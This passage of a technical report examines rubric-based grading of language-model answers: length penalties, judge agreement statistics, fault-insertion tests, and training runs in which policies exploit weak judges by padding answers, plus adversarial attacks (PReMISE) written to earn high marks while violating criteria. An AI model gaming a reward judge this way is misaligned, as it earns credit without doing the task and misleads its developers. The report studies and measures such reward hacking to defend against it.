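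|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 2,000 | 30 | 60 |
| 60 | 4,000 | 15 | 48 |
| −10 | 2,000 | −5 | −10 |
| −10 | 4,000 | −2.5 | −22 |

Under MoReBench's correction, doubling the length halves the score. A model that scores 60 before correction with 2,000 characters would need 120 with 4,000 to keep the same corrected score, but the scale ends at 100. With OpenAI's penalty, it would need 72.

When a model's average score is below zero, the correction rewards longer answers instead of penalising them. If the model averages −10, doubling the length of its answers raises its corrected score from −5 to −2.5, even if it adds only filler. Subtraction avoids this problem because it takes away the same number of points whatever the starting score.

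Division also gives length far more influence than quality when models' scores are close. Besides models' reasoning, the paper grades final answers from 14 models, whose scores range from 63.4 to 77.6. That is a difference of about a fifth, while the longest answers are three times as long as the shortest. Claude Sonnet 4 has the lowest score and the shortest answers, and the correction moves it to first place with 30.6. Apart from three swapped pairs of neighbours, the corrected ranking orders the models from shortest answers to longest.

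Reasoning lengths aren't always comparable between models. Companies such as OpenAI usually publish only a summary of a model's reasoning, so for those models the correction is based on the summary's length.

The problem is clearest with very short answers. The 14-character answer "Lease the van." earns 5 of the van rubric's 14 points for its recommendation, a score of 0.36. That works out to 25.5 per 1,000 characters, while a perfect answer of 1,000 characters gets 1. OpenAI's adjustment limits this bonus to about 12 points out of 100, even for an empty answer.

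### Length penalties as a training reward

OpenAI and *MOREBENCH* adjust scores for length after a model has written its answers, and OpenAI's prompts don't mention the penalty. If either formula were used as a reward, the model being trained could adapt to it. If the reward divided the score by length, the model could learn to write very short answers, such as "Lease the van.", or to add filler whenever its score was below zero.

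The linear penalty is safer, but its size is hard to choose. Suppose the speculative sentences about lease conditions are 100 characters each. OpenAI's HealthBench rate deducts 0.6 points out of 100 for each one. Before the penalty, the first sentence adds 4.3 points on average, because it has a 30% chance of earning 2 of the van rubric's 14 points, or 14.3% of the total. Each later sentence adds 30% less than the one before. The sixth still raises the average score slightly but the seventh lowers it, so the penalty limits the filler without preventing it.

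To make the policy stop after one sentence, the penalty would have to be about 15 points per 500 characters, five times OpenAI's rate. But a careful 500-character explanation of mileage limits would then lose more points than the 14.3 it earns. A penalty strong enough to remove the guesses would also remove the explanation, because both are the same length.

### Who decides what is padding

A fleet manager who has signed 50 leases already knows that they limit mileage, but a florist leasing a first van may not, and could face a large bill at the end of the contract. The van rubric gives 2 points for mentioning the limits in either case. PRBench also includes both kinds of user. Experts ask 74% of its finance questions and 53% of its law questions, and non-experts ask the rest, so a definition that helps the non-experts would be filler for the experts.

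Wu and colleagues' relevance model also made mistakes about background information. It was right about 70% of the time, and all 20 of the errors they examined concerned background, not a direct answer to the question. In some cases, people had accepted background that the model rejected. In others, people had marked a passage as irrelevant even though it was closely related to the question. The training labels reflect what the people who made them considered useful, and other readers might have judged the passages differently.

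Readers can disagree about citations in the same way. Zhao and colleagues' rubrics give points for naming the medical guideline behind a conclusion, although the prompts only ask the model to interpret the case. The models earned 16.5% of the points on the criteria that cover this, and a correct answer could still lose them. A patient might skip the name of a guideline, but Zhao and colleagues defend the requirement because it lets a clinician check the advice.

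The rubric's writer can settle some of these cases by deciding who the reader is before writing the criteria. If the user mentions that the firm already runs 50 leased vans, the rubric can penalise an explanation of what a lease is, but if the user mentions that the owner has never leased anything, the same explanation can earn a point. When the question doesn't show how much the reader knows, a small penalty for repetition is easier to defend than one for background, since few readers of either kind need the same recommendation three times.

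## Checking that the judge grades consistently

A penalty for padding works only if the judge detects padding. Rao and Callison-Burch had Google's Gemini 3 Flash grade 100 chatbot conversations on several qualities, including response length. Its length grades matched the reference labels 81% of the time, but it identified only 14% of the verbose responses, compared with 70% of the brief ones. If a judge detected padding in answers about the van at the same 14% rate, the 1-point penalty would deduct an average of only 0.14 points from padded answers.

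### Agreement beyond chance

Suppose a tax adviser and a judge both check 100 answers about the van for the invented tax rule.

| | Judge: met | Judge: not met | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser: met | 2 | 8 | 10 |
| Adviser: not met | 1 | 89 | 90 |
| Total | 3 | 97 | 100 |

The judge and the adviser agree on 91 answers, but the judge missed eight of the ten invented rules. A judge that marked every answer "not met" would agree with the adviser on 90.

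Cohen's kappa corrects for the agreement that two graders would reach by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement depends on how often each grader gives each verdict. Here both graders would say "met" by chance in 0.10 × 0.03 = 0.3% of cases and "not met" in 0.90 × 0.97 = 87.3%, a total of 87.6%. Kappa is therefore (0.91 − 0.876) / (1 − 0.876) = 0.27, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. The judge that always says "not met" gets 0.

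Macro F1 instead gives a rare verdict as much influence as a common one. For each verdict,

F1 = 2 × (cases where both graders give it) / (times the judge gives it + times the adviser gives it)

and macro F1 is the average over the verdicts. For "met", F1 is 4/(3 + 10) = 0.31, and for "not met" it is 178/(97 + 90) = 0.95, so macro F1 is 0.63. The judge that always says "not met" gets 0.47.

Both measures reveal the problem when researchers calculate them for this criterion alone, but not when they pool it with others. Suppose the same judge also gives 900 verdicts on reward criteria. The answer meets the criterion in half of these cases, and the judge is right 90% of the time in each half. Over all 1,000 verdicts, kappa is 0.80. Kappa would be 0.82 if the judge had found all ten invented rules and raised no false alarms, so a developer who saw only the pooled figure could hardly tell the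 two judges apart.

### What the benchmarks found

Akyürek and colleagues had two experts and several candidate judges grade responses from GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 101 PRBench tasks, then pooled the verdicts.

| Grader | Average kappa with experts | Average macro F1 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0.605 | 0.802 |
| o4-mini | 0.603 | 0.801 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.535 | 0.765 |
| The other expert | 0.589 | 0.813 |

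The two better judges agree with an expert about as well as a second expert does, and Akyürek and colleagues chose o4-mini because it cost less. But the experts didn't agree especially well with each other. If about half the criteria were met, a kappa of 0.59 would mean they disagreed on about one verdict in five.

For MoReBench, two experts graded responses from three models to 100 dilemmas, with a kappa of 0.75. The researchers picked one expert's labels at random as the reference for 7,176 verdicts, so even a perfect judge would be marked wrong wherever that expert made a mistake. They calculated macro F1 separately for each of the three models and each of two kinds of dilemma, and kept the lowest of the five figures so that good results on some models couldn't make up for a poor result on another. GPT-5 was the best judge, at 77.5. MoReBench uses the open model gpt-oss-120b, which scored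 76.3 and cost $1.91 to run, compared with $156.12 for GPT-5.

Sharma and colleagues compared three judges with nine human annotators on 303 research reports. Macro F1 was 0.72 to 0.76 when the only verdicts were "satisfied" and "not satisfied", and 0.53 to 0.57 when "partially satisfied" was added. They conclude that partial credit adds ambiguity without making the scores more discriminating. Part of the drop comes from the measure, because random guessing between equally common verdicts gives a macro F1 of about 0.50 with two verdicts and 0.33 with three. Even allowing for this, the judges did worse with three verdicts.

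The wording effects found on Gemini's reports held for all three agents. Short examples raised agreement by 1 to 4 points, and expansion by a language model lowered it by 15 to 22. A clearer rubric can also make judges agree more with each other without making their grades more accurate. *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026) found that clarifying rubrics without human labels increased agreement among judges but not between judges and people.

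Results elsewhere vary with the difficulty of the verdicts. In *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning* (2026), the judge used in training agreed with two of the paper's authors on 89.3% of 664 verdicts (kappa 0.76). *RubricEval* (2026) contains 3,486 verdicts on whether responses follow instructions. On its hard subset, GPT-4o, now an old model, was right only 56% of the time. Judges were more accurate when they graded one criterion at a time instead of a whole checklist at once, and when they reasoned explicitly before answering.

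### Which way the judge errs

Overall agreement figures don't show whether a judge says "met" too often or too rarely. The three judges in *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (2025) agreed with 89–98% of the violations people found, but with only 22–49% of the items people considered satisfied. The paper suggests that the judges were stricter than the experts about partly fulfilled criteria.

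*Verifying Agents in Rubric-Graded Environments* (2026) compared several automated graders built on Gemini 3 Flash. On one benchmark, two of them had F1 scores too close to tell apart, but one wrongly marked about 45 more criteria as unmet than the other in each grading run. According to the paper, a wrong "met" is more harmful in training because it rewards deficient work, while a wrong "not met" only withholds credit. This holds for criteria with positive weights, but the reverse is true for those with negative weights, where a wrong "not met" lets a flaw go unpenalized.

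| Judge's mistake | On a reward | On a penalty |
|---|---|---|
| "Met" when it isn't | Credits missing content | Deducts points for a fault the response doesn't have |
| "Not met" when it is | Withholds earned credit | Lets a real fault pass |

A judge that marks criteria "met" too rarely therefore gives too few points for useful content and deducts too few for faults. In the van rubric, it might withhold 3 points because an explanation of the tax rules is slightly incomplete, and fail to deduct points for an invented rule because the answer hedged it with "may".

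### What one wrong verdict does to the score

A criterion's weight determines how much a wrong verdict on it changes the score. The positive-total score divides by the 14 points available in the van rubric, so a wrong verdict on the invented tax rule changes it by 4/14, or 0.29. A wrong verdict on mileage limits, worth +2, changes it by 0.14, and one on padding changes it by 0.07. The min-normalised score divides by 21, so the same mistakes change it by 0.19, 0.10 and 0.05.

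Answer B leads Answer A by only 2 points, or 0.14, so a single mistake can reverse their order. Grading the two answers takes 14 verdicts. If exactly one is wrong, there are 14 possibilities:

- Four put Answer A ahead: missing A's invented rule, wrongly finding one in B, or denying B the credit for its recommendation or its cost comparison.
- Two produce a tie: missing A's logo section, or wrongly finding one in B.
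- The other eight leave B ahead.

A judge that is right 90% of the time, with independent errors, would get all 14 verdicts right only 23% of the time.

Averaging over many prompts cancels random mistakes but not consistent ones. Suppose one model invents a tax rule in 30% of its answers and another in 5%. With a perfect judge, the penalty makes their average scores differ by 0.07. The judge in the table of 100 answers detects one invented rule in five and rarely flags an answer without one. With that judge, the difference shrinks to about 0.01, no matter how many answers it grades.

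### Penalties and negated wording

PRBench, ResearchRubrics and MoReBench don't report agreement separately for criteria with negative weights, and nobody else appears to have reported it. If negative criteria are as common in MoReBench's test sample as in the whole benchmark, they account for about 620 of the 7,176 verdicts, too few to change the overall agreement figure much. The researchers could calculate agreement on negative criteria from their existing verdicts by splitting them by the sign of the weight.

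Tests of negated wording are also scarce. In the closest one, *NegT2IBench* (2026), models judge whether an image fits a list of statements. Putting the negative statements in negated form lowered the kappa of six judges by 7.8 to 18.8 points, including drops of 7.8 and 16.9 for the two largest models. The models also judged each item in both affirmative and negated form, which should always produce opposite answers. One 32-billion-parameter model reversed its answer for 77.5% of items, while an older 7-billion-parameter model did so for only 40.7%.

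If judges of text have the same weakness, they would make more mistakes with an avoidance criterion such as "Does not state that a firm leasing its first van pays no tax for a year" than with the penalty criterion, which leaves out the "not". That would favour penalty wording, but this is a guess until someone grades the same answers with both versions.

In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge*, Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues (2026) reversed the meaning of HealthBench criteria and left the responses unchanged. The judge reversed its verdict in only 16.8% of cases for responses from one model and 32.2% for responses from another. In a second test, they kept the criterion and compared a response written to satisfy it with one written to violate it. The judge gave the expected verdict on both responses in 37.7% of 493 cases.

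These results may be less alarming than they look, because the judge was Qwen2.5-7B, a small model from 2024, and another small model wrote the reversed criteria and the test responses. The researchers checked this material by hand but acknowledge that it may still contain errors. A reversed criterion also isn't always a strict negation. An answer that never mentions tax meets neither "Says the lease payments are deductible" nor "Says the lease payments are not deductible", so a judge that marks both "not met" is correct.

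Bagaria and colleagues also trained a classifier to predict the judge's verdicts from the criterion alone. It did better than chance, which they see as a sign that the wording of criteria influences judges. But it would also do better than chance with a perfect judge if some faults were rare. For example, most responses don't recommend designing a logo, so a classifier could usually predict the verdict on a criterion that penalizes that.

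To prevent confusion about signs, *RubricHub* (2026) warns its judge, as HealthBench-Psych does, that "met" doesn't mean "good". A negative criterion can also mislead a judge if it explains the fault by describing what a good answer would have contained, because the judge might look for that content instead of the fault. *LexRubric* (2026), a legal benchmark, therefore tells its judge to consider only whether the fault is present, and states whether each criterion is negative.

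### Inserting a fault into a good answer

A developer can test the judge by inserting faults into good answers. If 2% of answers invent a tax rule, an expert would have to read about 1,000 answers to find 20 examples. Inserting an invented rule into 20 good answers is much quicker, and the developer knows the correct verdict.

The procedure starts with an answer that meets all four reward criteria in the van rubric and has no faults, so its positive-total score is 1.00. Each test makes one change and compares the new score with the intended score.

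| Change | Intended score | Wrong score | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add the claim that the firm pays no tax for a year | 0.71 | 1.00 | The judge missed the claim |
| Add the same claim | 0.71 | 0.50 | The judge also withheld credit for correct tax treatment |
| Add a section on designing a logo | 0.86 | 0.79 | The judge also counted it as padding |
| Repeat the recommendation twice | 0.93 | 1.00 | The judge didn't notice the repetition |
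| Add a warning that there is no first-year exemption | 1.00 | 0.71 | The judge reacted to the topic and not the claim |

The last change should not lower the score. Without harmless changes like this one, a judge that deducts points for any added text would pass every test. The developer should also check the individual verdicts, because two mistakes can cancel out and leave the total correct. A score of 0.71 could mean that the judge missed the false claim and wrongly withdrew the 4 points for the cost comparison.

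In *Evaluating Rubric Generation with Interventional Transfer*, Skalnes, Price and colleagues (2026) used edits of this kind to compare rubrics. They had a model edit responses to 105 HealthBench questions, changing each response as little as possible so that it would pass or fail a single criterion. Other verdicts often changed too. When an edit turned a pass into a fail on one criterion in the physicians' rubric, at least one other criterion in that rubric also went from pass to fail 53% of the time. For edits in the other direction, the figure was 29%. Overlapping criteria can cause this, and so can edits that change more than they should, so someone needs to read the edited responses before blaming the judge.

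A small number of insertions gives only a rough estimate of the judge's detection rate. If a judge catches 18 out of 20 false claims, its measured rate is 90%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 68% to 99%. Even a judge that catches all 20 could be missing one in six. Inserted faults may also be easier to spot than natural ones, particularly if a model wrote them and they clash with the surrounding text, so false claims copied from real answers make a fairer test.

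MoReBench tested the whole score instead of single verdicts. For the 30 dilemmas with strong arguments on both sides, experts also wrote weak and medium arguments, and the rubrics gave the three levels significantly different scores. This shows that the scores broadly follow the quality of the arguments, but it doesn't show whether the penalties contribute anything.

### Changing the weights

A developer can rescore stored verdicts with different weights. Answer A scores 11 points minus the penalty for the invented tax rule, and Answer B scores 9, so B wins if the penalty is more than 2. The chosen penalty of 4 leaves a fair margin of 2 points.

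The margin is smaller if several weights change together. Both answers meet the criteria on the recommendation and the cost comparison, so only the other five criteria affect their order. Answer A gains 5 points from two rewards and loses 7 to three penalties. If those rewards were 20% larger and the penalties 20% smaller, it would gain 6 and lose 5.6, which would put it ahead. If the weights could be off by 20%, the writer can't be sure that Answer B is better.

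To compare models over a whole benchmark, a developer could draw 1,000 random sets of weights, varying each weight within a plausible range around its original value, and count how often each model comes first. A model that comes first in 990 of them has a secure lead, while one that comes first in 600 is roughly tied with its rival. The range shouldn't be too narrow, since Aich and colleagues found that experts' weights only loosely followed a panel's view of what was essential. The developer could also try equal weights, and the original weights without the penalties. If removing the penalties leaves every model's rank unchanged, either the models make similar mistakes or the judge isn't detecting them.

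### Repeating the grading

The simplest check is to grade the same responses again. Akyürek and colleagues ran each evaluation on the full benchmark three times and reported the average with a confidence interval. Repetition measures only random variation, so it won't reveal an error the judge makes every time, such as missing every invented tax rule.

For the same reason, taking a majority vote over repeated verdicts helps less than it might seem. If a judge made independent mistakes 10% of the time, a vote over three attempts would reduce the error rate to 2.8%. When Rao and Callison-Burch took votes over three or five attempts by the same model, Gemini 3 Flash's accuracy rose by at most 1.1 percentage points and GPT-5.4-nano's fell by 2.0 to 4.1. They ran each configuration only once, so small differences may be noise, but nothing in these results suggests that the mistakes were independent.

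A judge can also change its verdict when its instructions are reworded. *JudgeSense* (2026) tested 25 judges on 880 items and found that rewording the instructions made their verdicts less consistent on all four tasks. It recommends comparing a judge's consistency after rewording with its consistency when the same wording is repeated. If a judge gives the same verdict 95% of the time on repetition and 90% after rewording, the wording accounts for only 5 of the 10 points of inconsistency.

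Switching to a different judge is a stronger test. Rao and Callison-Burch used two judges, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, to grade three research agents on 65 questions about AI research. The judges gave the same verdict 78.5% of the time, with a kappa of 0.53. Both ranked Google's agent first, OpenAI's second and Grok's third. Claude scored Google's agent 0.692 and OpenAI's 0.620, a gap unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.003). Gemini scored them 0.810 and 0.771, a smaller gap that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.219). The judges disagreed more often on criteria for critical analysis (27.9%) than on criteria for lists or depth (14–15%).

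Rao and Callison-Burch's software, Autorubric, also lets a judge answer "cannot assess", which is useful when the judge can't verify that a tax rule exists. In their benchmark runs, Autorubric left criteria with that answer out of the score. Leaving out a reward reduces the points available, but leaving out a penalty gives the same positive-total score as deciding that the fault is absent. An invented rule that the judge can't check would therefore not lower the score, so it is safer to send those cases to a person.

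Even a judge that passes all these checks may be easy to fool. *PReMISE* (Roy, Pujari and colleagues, 2026) tested this for rubrics that apply to many prompts and give marks from 0 to 10 on each criterion. For each criterion, an attacking model wrote 500 responses meant to earn a high mark while violating the criterion's purpose. An attack succeeded if the judge gave the response at least 7 and a separate model, which didn't see the mark, confirmed the violation. *PReMISE* also measured agreement between three judges (using Krippendorff's alpha, a relative of kappa) and how often one judge changed its preferred response when asked again. The table shows the results for rubrics from three existing methods (AgentEval, Inverse CAI and Auto-Rubric).

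| Rubrics from | Agreement between judges | Preference changed on repetition | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentEval | 0.58 | 28% | 33% |
| Inverse CAI | 0.56 | 38% | 52% |
| Auto-Rubric | 0.32 | 14% | 30% |

Judges agreed about equally well on the first two sets of rubrics, but attacks on the second succeeded far more often. Auto-Rubric had the lowest agreement and the fewest successful attacks. On average, each of its criteria applied to only 3% of prompts, which may partly explain why preferences rarely changed.

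Roy and colleagues then revised their own rubrics using examples of wrong verdicts. For example, they added clauses about what not to reward or capped the mark for responses with a particular defect. Successful attacks fell from 46.4% to 36.0%, while agreement between judges barely changed, from 0.531 to 0.519. All the attack figures are approximate because a majority of three human annotators confirmed only 72.7% of the violations that the checking model reported.

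## What happens when a model is trained on the score

Training can lead a model to bad answers that the judge accepts, even if nobody searches for them as an attacker would. It makes every answer that scores above its group's average more likely, including answers that scored well only because the judge made a mistake. Errors that partly cancel out on a benchmark can therefore build up in training.

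### A weak judge and a strong one

Mahmoud and colleagues measured this in four training runs of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model. Two runs used medical questions and two used scientific ones. In each subject, a weak judge (GPT-4o-mini) scored one run and a strong judge (GPT-OSS-120B) scored the other. Both judges are OpenAI models. The rubrics came from RubricHub. A panel of three stronger models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) also graded answers at regular intervals against the same rubrics, but its grades didn't affect the training.

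On the untrained model's answers, the weak judge agreed with the panel's majority on 83% of medical verdicts and 76% of scientific ones. The strong judge agreed on 92% in both subjects. As the model adapted to the judge during training, the researchers calculated an exploitation rate every 25 steps. This rate takes the criteria that the judge has begun to credit since the last check and measures the share of their weight that all three panel members reject. Suppose the judge newly credits an answer about the van for its cost comparison (4 points), tax treatment (3) and mileage limits (2), and all three panel members reject only the tax treatment. The exploitation rate is then 3/9, or 33%.

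| Subject | Weak judge, start | Weak judge, end | Strong judge, throughout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 39% | 65% | 15–21% |
| Science | 63% | 75% | 19–28% |

By the end of the weak-judge runs, the panel rejected most of the new credit the judge gave. The judge's scores kept rising while the panel's levelled off. Results for medicine were similar on HealthBench, which wasn't used in training. The policy trained with the weak judge rose from 0.214 to 0.293 by step 200 and then slipped to 0.277, while the one trained with the strong judge reached 0.319 and stayed close to that. A larger policy didn't help, since exploitation rose by the same amount, about 25 points, in versions with 14 and 32 billion parameters trained with the weak judge.

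However, the panel may not be much better than the strong judge. On separate sets of verdicts by human experts, the strong judge had a macro F1 of about 80 in both subjects, and the panel members had 79 to 81. The panel may have wrongly rejected some of the credit in the strong-judge runs, although requiring all three members to agree makes this less likely.

### Three kinds of judge error

Mahmoud and colleagues used a language model to describe why the training judge had wrongly given credit in each case, then sorted the descriptions into three groups. The van examples are this report's own illustrations.

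| Error | Share of cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Credits part of a requirement | 36.0% | Accepts a cost comparison that covers three years of leasing and five of owning |
| Treats something implied as stated | 34.6% | Finds a "clear recommendation" in figures that favour leasing |
| Accepts something close to the required claim | 29.4% | Credits correct tax treatment because the answer discusses tax |

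The weak judge made about seven times as many of these errors as the strong one, but the mix of error types was nearly the same for both and barely changed during training. Better judges therefore seem to make fewer mistakes of the same kinds, and the advice to keep criteria atomic and exact applies to them too. *MetaRubric* (2026) tests for undeserved credit more directly, by removing from an answer the evidence that a criterion requires and checking whether the judge still gives credit.

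A developer who can't afford a panel needs another way to know when to stop training. Mahmoud and colleagues put the rubric into the prompt of the model being trained, had it write answers, and measured how much less probable those answers became when the model saw only the question. This gap shrinks as the model learns to write as if it had read the rubric. The gap kept shrinking until the end of training with the strong judge, but with the weak judge it stopped shrinking partway through, within 100 steps of the panel's highest score. The weak judge's own scores peaked at or near the end, so a developer watching only those scores would have had no reason to stop earlier.

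Much of the difficulty in the same experiment was knowing what to include. As judged by the panel, the untrained model earned about 25% of the available points on medical questions. It earned 75% when it could read the rubric, far more than any policy trained with the weak judge earned without seeing the rubric.

### When the judge applies the rubric well

A better judge removed most of the false credit but didn't stop the answers from getting worse. Mahmoud and colleagues had the panel compare the original model with the medical policy trained by the strong judge. With the rubric, the panel preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts. Without it, the same three models preferred the original on 78.4%. They also rated the answers from 1 to 7 without the rubric:

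| Quality | Original model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

All three panel members agreed on the direction of these changes. Training with the weak judge lowered overall quality more than twice as much as training with the strong judge in medicine, and about five times as much in science. The model trained with the strong judge in science came closest to winning half its comparisons, at 37.6%.

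The instructions for these ratings put long answers at some disadvantage because they base the correctness score on the number of false claims, with five or more getting the lowest score. An answer with five errors among 50 claims therefore scores lower than one with two errors among ten, although the second has twice the error rate. Counting this way is defensible, because a single false claim can mislead a reader no matter how many true ones surround it. But part of the fall in correctness may reflect longer answers rather than less reliable ones.

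The correlations fit that reading. Mahmoud and colleagues compared answers to the same question at different stages of training, so that differences in question difficulty wouldn't distort the result. Answers that met more presence-based criteria tended to be longer (a correlation of 0.53) and to contain more false claims (0.20). The share of claims that were false had almost no correlation with the number of these criteria met (−0.01).

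### Are missing penalties the cause?

The rubrics put only 8.6% of their weight on absence-based criteria. During training, the average medical answer grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters. The share of presence-based criteria that answers met, by weight, rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the absence-based share fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. Mahmoud and colleagues suggest that the rubrics caused the fall in quality by rewarding added content much more than they discouraged errors and padding.

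This evidence is correlational, and the researchers propose training with more penalties as a next step. They also ran each configuration only once, so they can't say how much results would vary between runs.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* reports a similar reversal in medicine but explains it differently. Training raised a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model's HealthBench score from 26.6 to 32.1, but its score fell from 54.1 to 26.0 on criteria that a group of physicians had agreed on and that the training hadn't used. The researchers then kept the wording of every training criterion and changed only how the points combined, so that a group of related criteria earned no points unless the answer met all of them. This recovered about a third of the loss, which suggests that at least part of the problem was that easy points could make up for missing the most important advice.

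They also tested the reward before any training by editing 300 of the untrained model's answers.

| Edit | Change in the ordinary rubric reward |
|---|---|
| Reword without changing the meaning | About +1 |
| Name one more concrete item | +7.3 |
| Recommend an unnecessary, risky medical test | +0.3 |
| Delete the most important recommendation | −0.9 |

Only the extra item changed the reward by more than rewording did. No criterion penalised the unnecessary test, which supports the explanation based on missing penalties. Deleting the main recommendation lowered the reward only slightly, which is a fault in the rewards that penalties for false or irrelevant content wouldn't correct.

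The paper's full method adds a "failure clause" to each group of criteria, which cancels all the credit for that group if the response has a specified fault, such as delaying urgent care. With these clauses, recommending the unnecessary test lowered the reward by 5.8 points. After training, the score on the physicians' criteria was 36.8, so the method recovered 10.8 of the 28.1 points lost, only slightly more than grouping alone.

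### Raising the weights of criteria against faults

The obvious remedy is to penalize faults more heavily. Ryu, Kim and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Eat Your Precision*, with the same small Qwen model and the same medical rubrics. One training run raised the weights of absence-based criteria. Another kept the original weights but added two general criteria to every rubric, requiring that every part of the answer be necessary and every claim be correct. GPT-5.4 then compared each trained model with the original, using the rubric-free instructions of Mahmoud and colleagues.

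| Training reward | Average length in characters | Wins over the original | Wins on HealthBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rubric as written | 9,195 | 3.1% | 7.1% |
| Raised absence-based weights | 9,106 | 8.5% | 6.3% |
| Two general criteria added | 8,457 | 4.3% | 18.5% |

The original model's answers averaged 2,432 characters. Every version wrote more than three times as much and nearly always lost. Raising the weights gained about five percentage points on the test questions but nothing on HealthBench.

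A larger weight can work when a criterion names the fault. Suppose the van rubric has its four rewards and one avoidance criterion, "Does not state that a firm leasing its first van pays no tax for a year". Dividing the points earned by the total weight gives these scores:

| Weight of the avoidance criterion | Answer A (invents the rule) | Answer B (does not) |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 14/18 = 0.78 | 13/18 = 0.72 |
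| 12 | 14/26 = 0.54 | 21/26 = 0.81 |

Tripling the weight puts Answer B ahead. But no weight on this criterion would penalize Answer A for its section on logos or its repeated conclusion, because the criterion doesn't cover them. The trained medical model had similar faults. In one of the paper's examples, it answers a question about coughing, signs off with "Stay well! Qwen", and then answers the same question several more times. A rubric written in advance is unlikely to include a criterion against this kind of repetition.

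The way the researchers raised the weights is another possible reason for the weak result. The language model that graded the answers also decided which criteria were absence-based and chose a new weight for each, instead of multiplying each weight by a fixed number. It based the new weight partly on its estimate of the damage the particular answer had done, so the same criterion could have different weights for two answers in the same group. If the model chose a weight of 8 for one answer and 12 for another, and both had the same verdicts as Answer B, they would score 0.77 and 0.81, and training would favour one over the other for no good reason.

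The model also had to treat any criterion that both required and prohibited something as absence-based. Raising the weight of such a criterion, like "Lists three treatments without recommending antibiotics", also increases the reward for listing treatments. Ryu and colleagues don't report which weights the model chose, so we can't tell from the test what a fixed set of larger penalties would do.

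It also couldn't have shown a further increase in length, because training limited the policy's answers to about 2,000 tokens, or roughly 9,000 characters of English, and many answers in all three runs probably reached that limit.

None of these rubrics subtracts points, unlike the "penalty-only" criteria in *ComplexConstraints and Beyond* (2026). Replacing a penalty with an equivalent criterion that awards points for avoiding the same fault leaves the differences between answers' scores unchanged, so the lack of penalties matters less than it may seem.

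The two general criteria probably failed for a simpler reason. Each gets only one verdict for the whole answer, as does a single penalty for padding or false claims. The original model's answers contain about 18 sentences. If each sentence had a 90% chance of being necessary, independently of the others, all 18 would be necessary, and the answer would pass, 15% of the time. An answer of 60 sentences would pass 0.2% of the time. A criterion that every answer in a group fails doesn't affect training.

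### Scoring every sentence

Ryu and colleagues therefore replaced the reward instead of adjusting the rubric. An ordinary rubric score measures what they call recall, the share of the required content that an answer contains. Their method, FORK, also measures precision, the share of the answer's sentences that are both necessary and correct. It works as follows:

1. A language model splits the answer into units of about one sentence, leaving out greetings and headings.
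2. The judge grades the answer against the rubric as usual. Recall is the weight of the criteria it meets divided by the total weight.
3. For each criterion that the answer meets, the judge finds the sentences that contribute to meeting it. The criterion has one unit of credit, which those sentences share equally.
4. The judge chooses a threshold for this answer. A sentence is necessary if its total credit reaches the threshold and it doesn't just repeat an earlier sentence.
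5. The judge checks whether each sentence is factually correct, without regard to whether it is necessary.
6. Precision is the number of sentences that pass both checks divided by the number of sentences.
7. The reward combines precision and recall.

Suppose an answer about the van has ten sentences and meets all four reward criteria, but the rubric now offers another 6 points for things the answer leaves out. Recall is 14/20, or 0.7. The judge sets the threshold at 0.3.

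| Sentences | Number | Credit for each | Number that count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation, made once and repeated twice | 3 | 1/3 | 1 |
| Cost comparison | 2 | 1/2 | 2 |
| Correct tax treatment | 2 | 1/2 | 2 |
| Mileage limits, with a wrong figure | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Designing a logo | 2 | 0 | 0 |

Five of the ten sentences count, so precision is 0.5. The reward is the harmonic mean of the two figures, known as the F1 score:

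F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2 × 0.5 × 0.7 / 1.2 = 0.58

Deleting the repeats and the logo section would raise precision to 5/6 and the reward to 0.76, with recall unchanged. Adding filler would no longer raise the reward. Suppose the model instead adds five speculative sentences, and one of them meets another criterion, worth 2 points. Recall rises to 0.8, which would raise an ordinary rubric score, but precision falls to 6/15, or 0.4, and the reward drops to 0.53.

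A developer can give recall more influence with the general formula

Fβ = (1 + β²) × precision × recall / (β² × precision + recall)

in which β = 1 gives the F1 score and a larger β favours recall. A plain average of the two figures worked less well, because the policy could make up for low recall with high precision. Its recall was 26.2%, compared with 32.5% for F1.

The table compares FORK with two simpler rewards on the medical questions. In one, the judge decides directly whether each sentence is necessary and correct, without the credit calculation. In the other, the judge compares the policy's answer with the original model's on coverage, correctness and necessity, and the policy earns 1 point for a better answer, half a point for a tie and nothing for a worse one.

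| Training reward | Recall | Precision | Length | Wins over the original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 22.6% | 46.6% | 2,432 | |
| Rubric as written | 35.7% | 25.5% | 9,195 | 3.1% |
| Overall preference | 27.5% | 47.5% | 3,584 | 65.4% |
| Direct verdict on each sentence | 33.8% | 47.7% | 4,312 | 44.0% |
| FORK, β = 1 | 32.5% | 53.2% | 3,533 | 68.0% |

FORK's recall is 3.2 points lower than the ordinary rubric reward's. With β = 1.25, recall recovers to 35.8% but precision falls to 49.0%. The direct verdicts use necessity and correctness, which had almost no effect as general criteria for the whole answer. Applying them to each sentence and combining the result with recall raised the win rate from 4.3% to 44.0%. Most of FORK's advantage over an ordinary rubric may therefore come from counting faults separately rather than from how it assigns credit.

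FORK mostly prevented a loss of accuracy rather than improving it. On the scale from 1 to 7, the FORK model scored 4.81 for factual correctness, compared with 4.90 for the original model and 3.77 for the one trained on the rubric as written. Its responses were much more complete than the original model's (5.73 against 4.83) but less concise (4.49 against 5.58).

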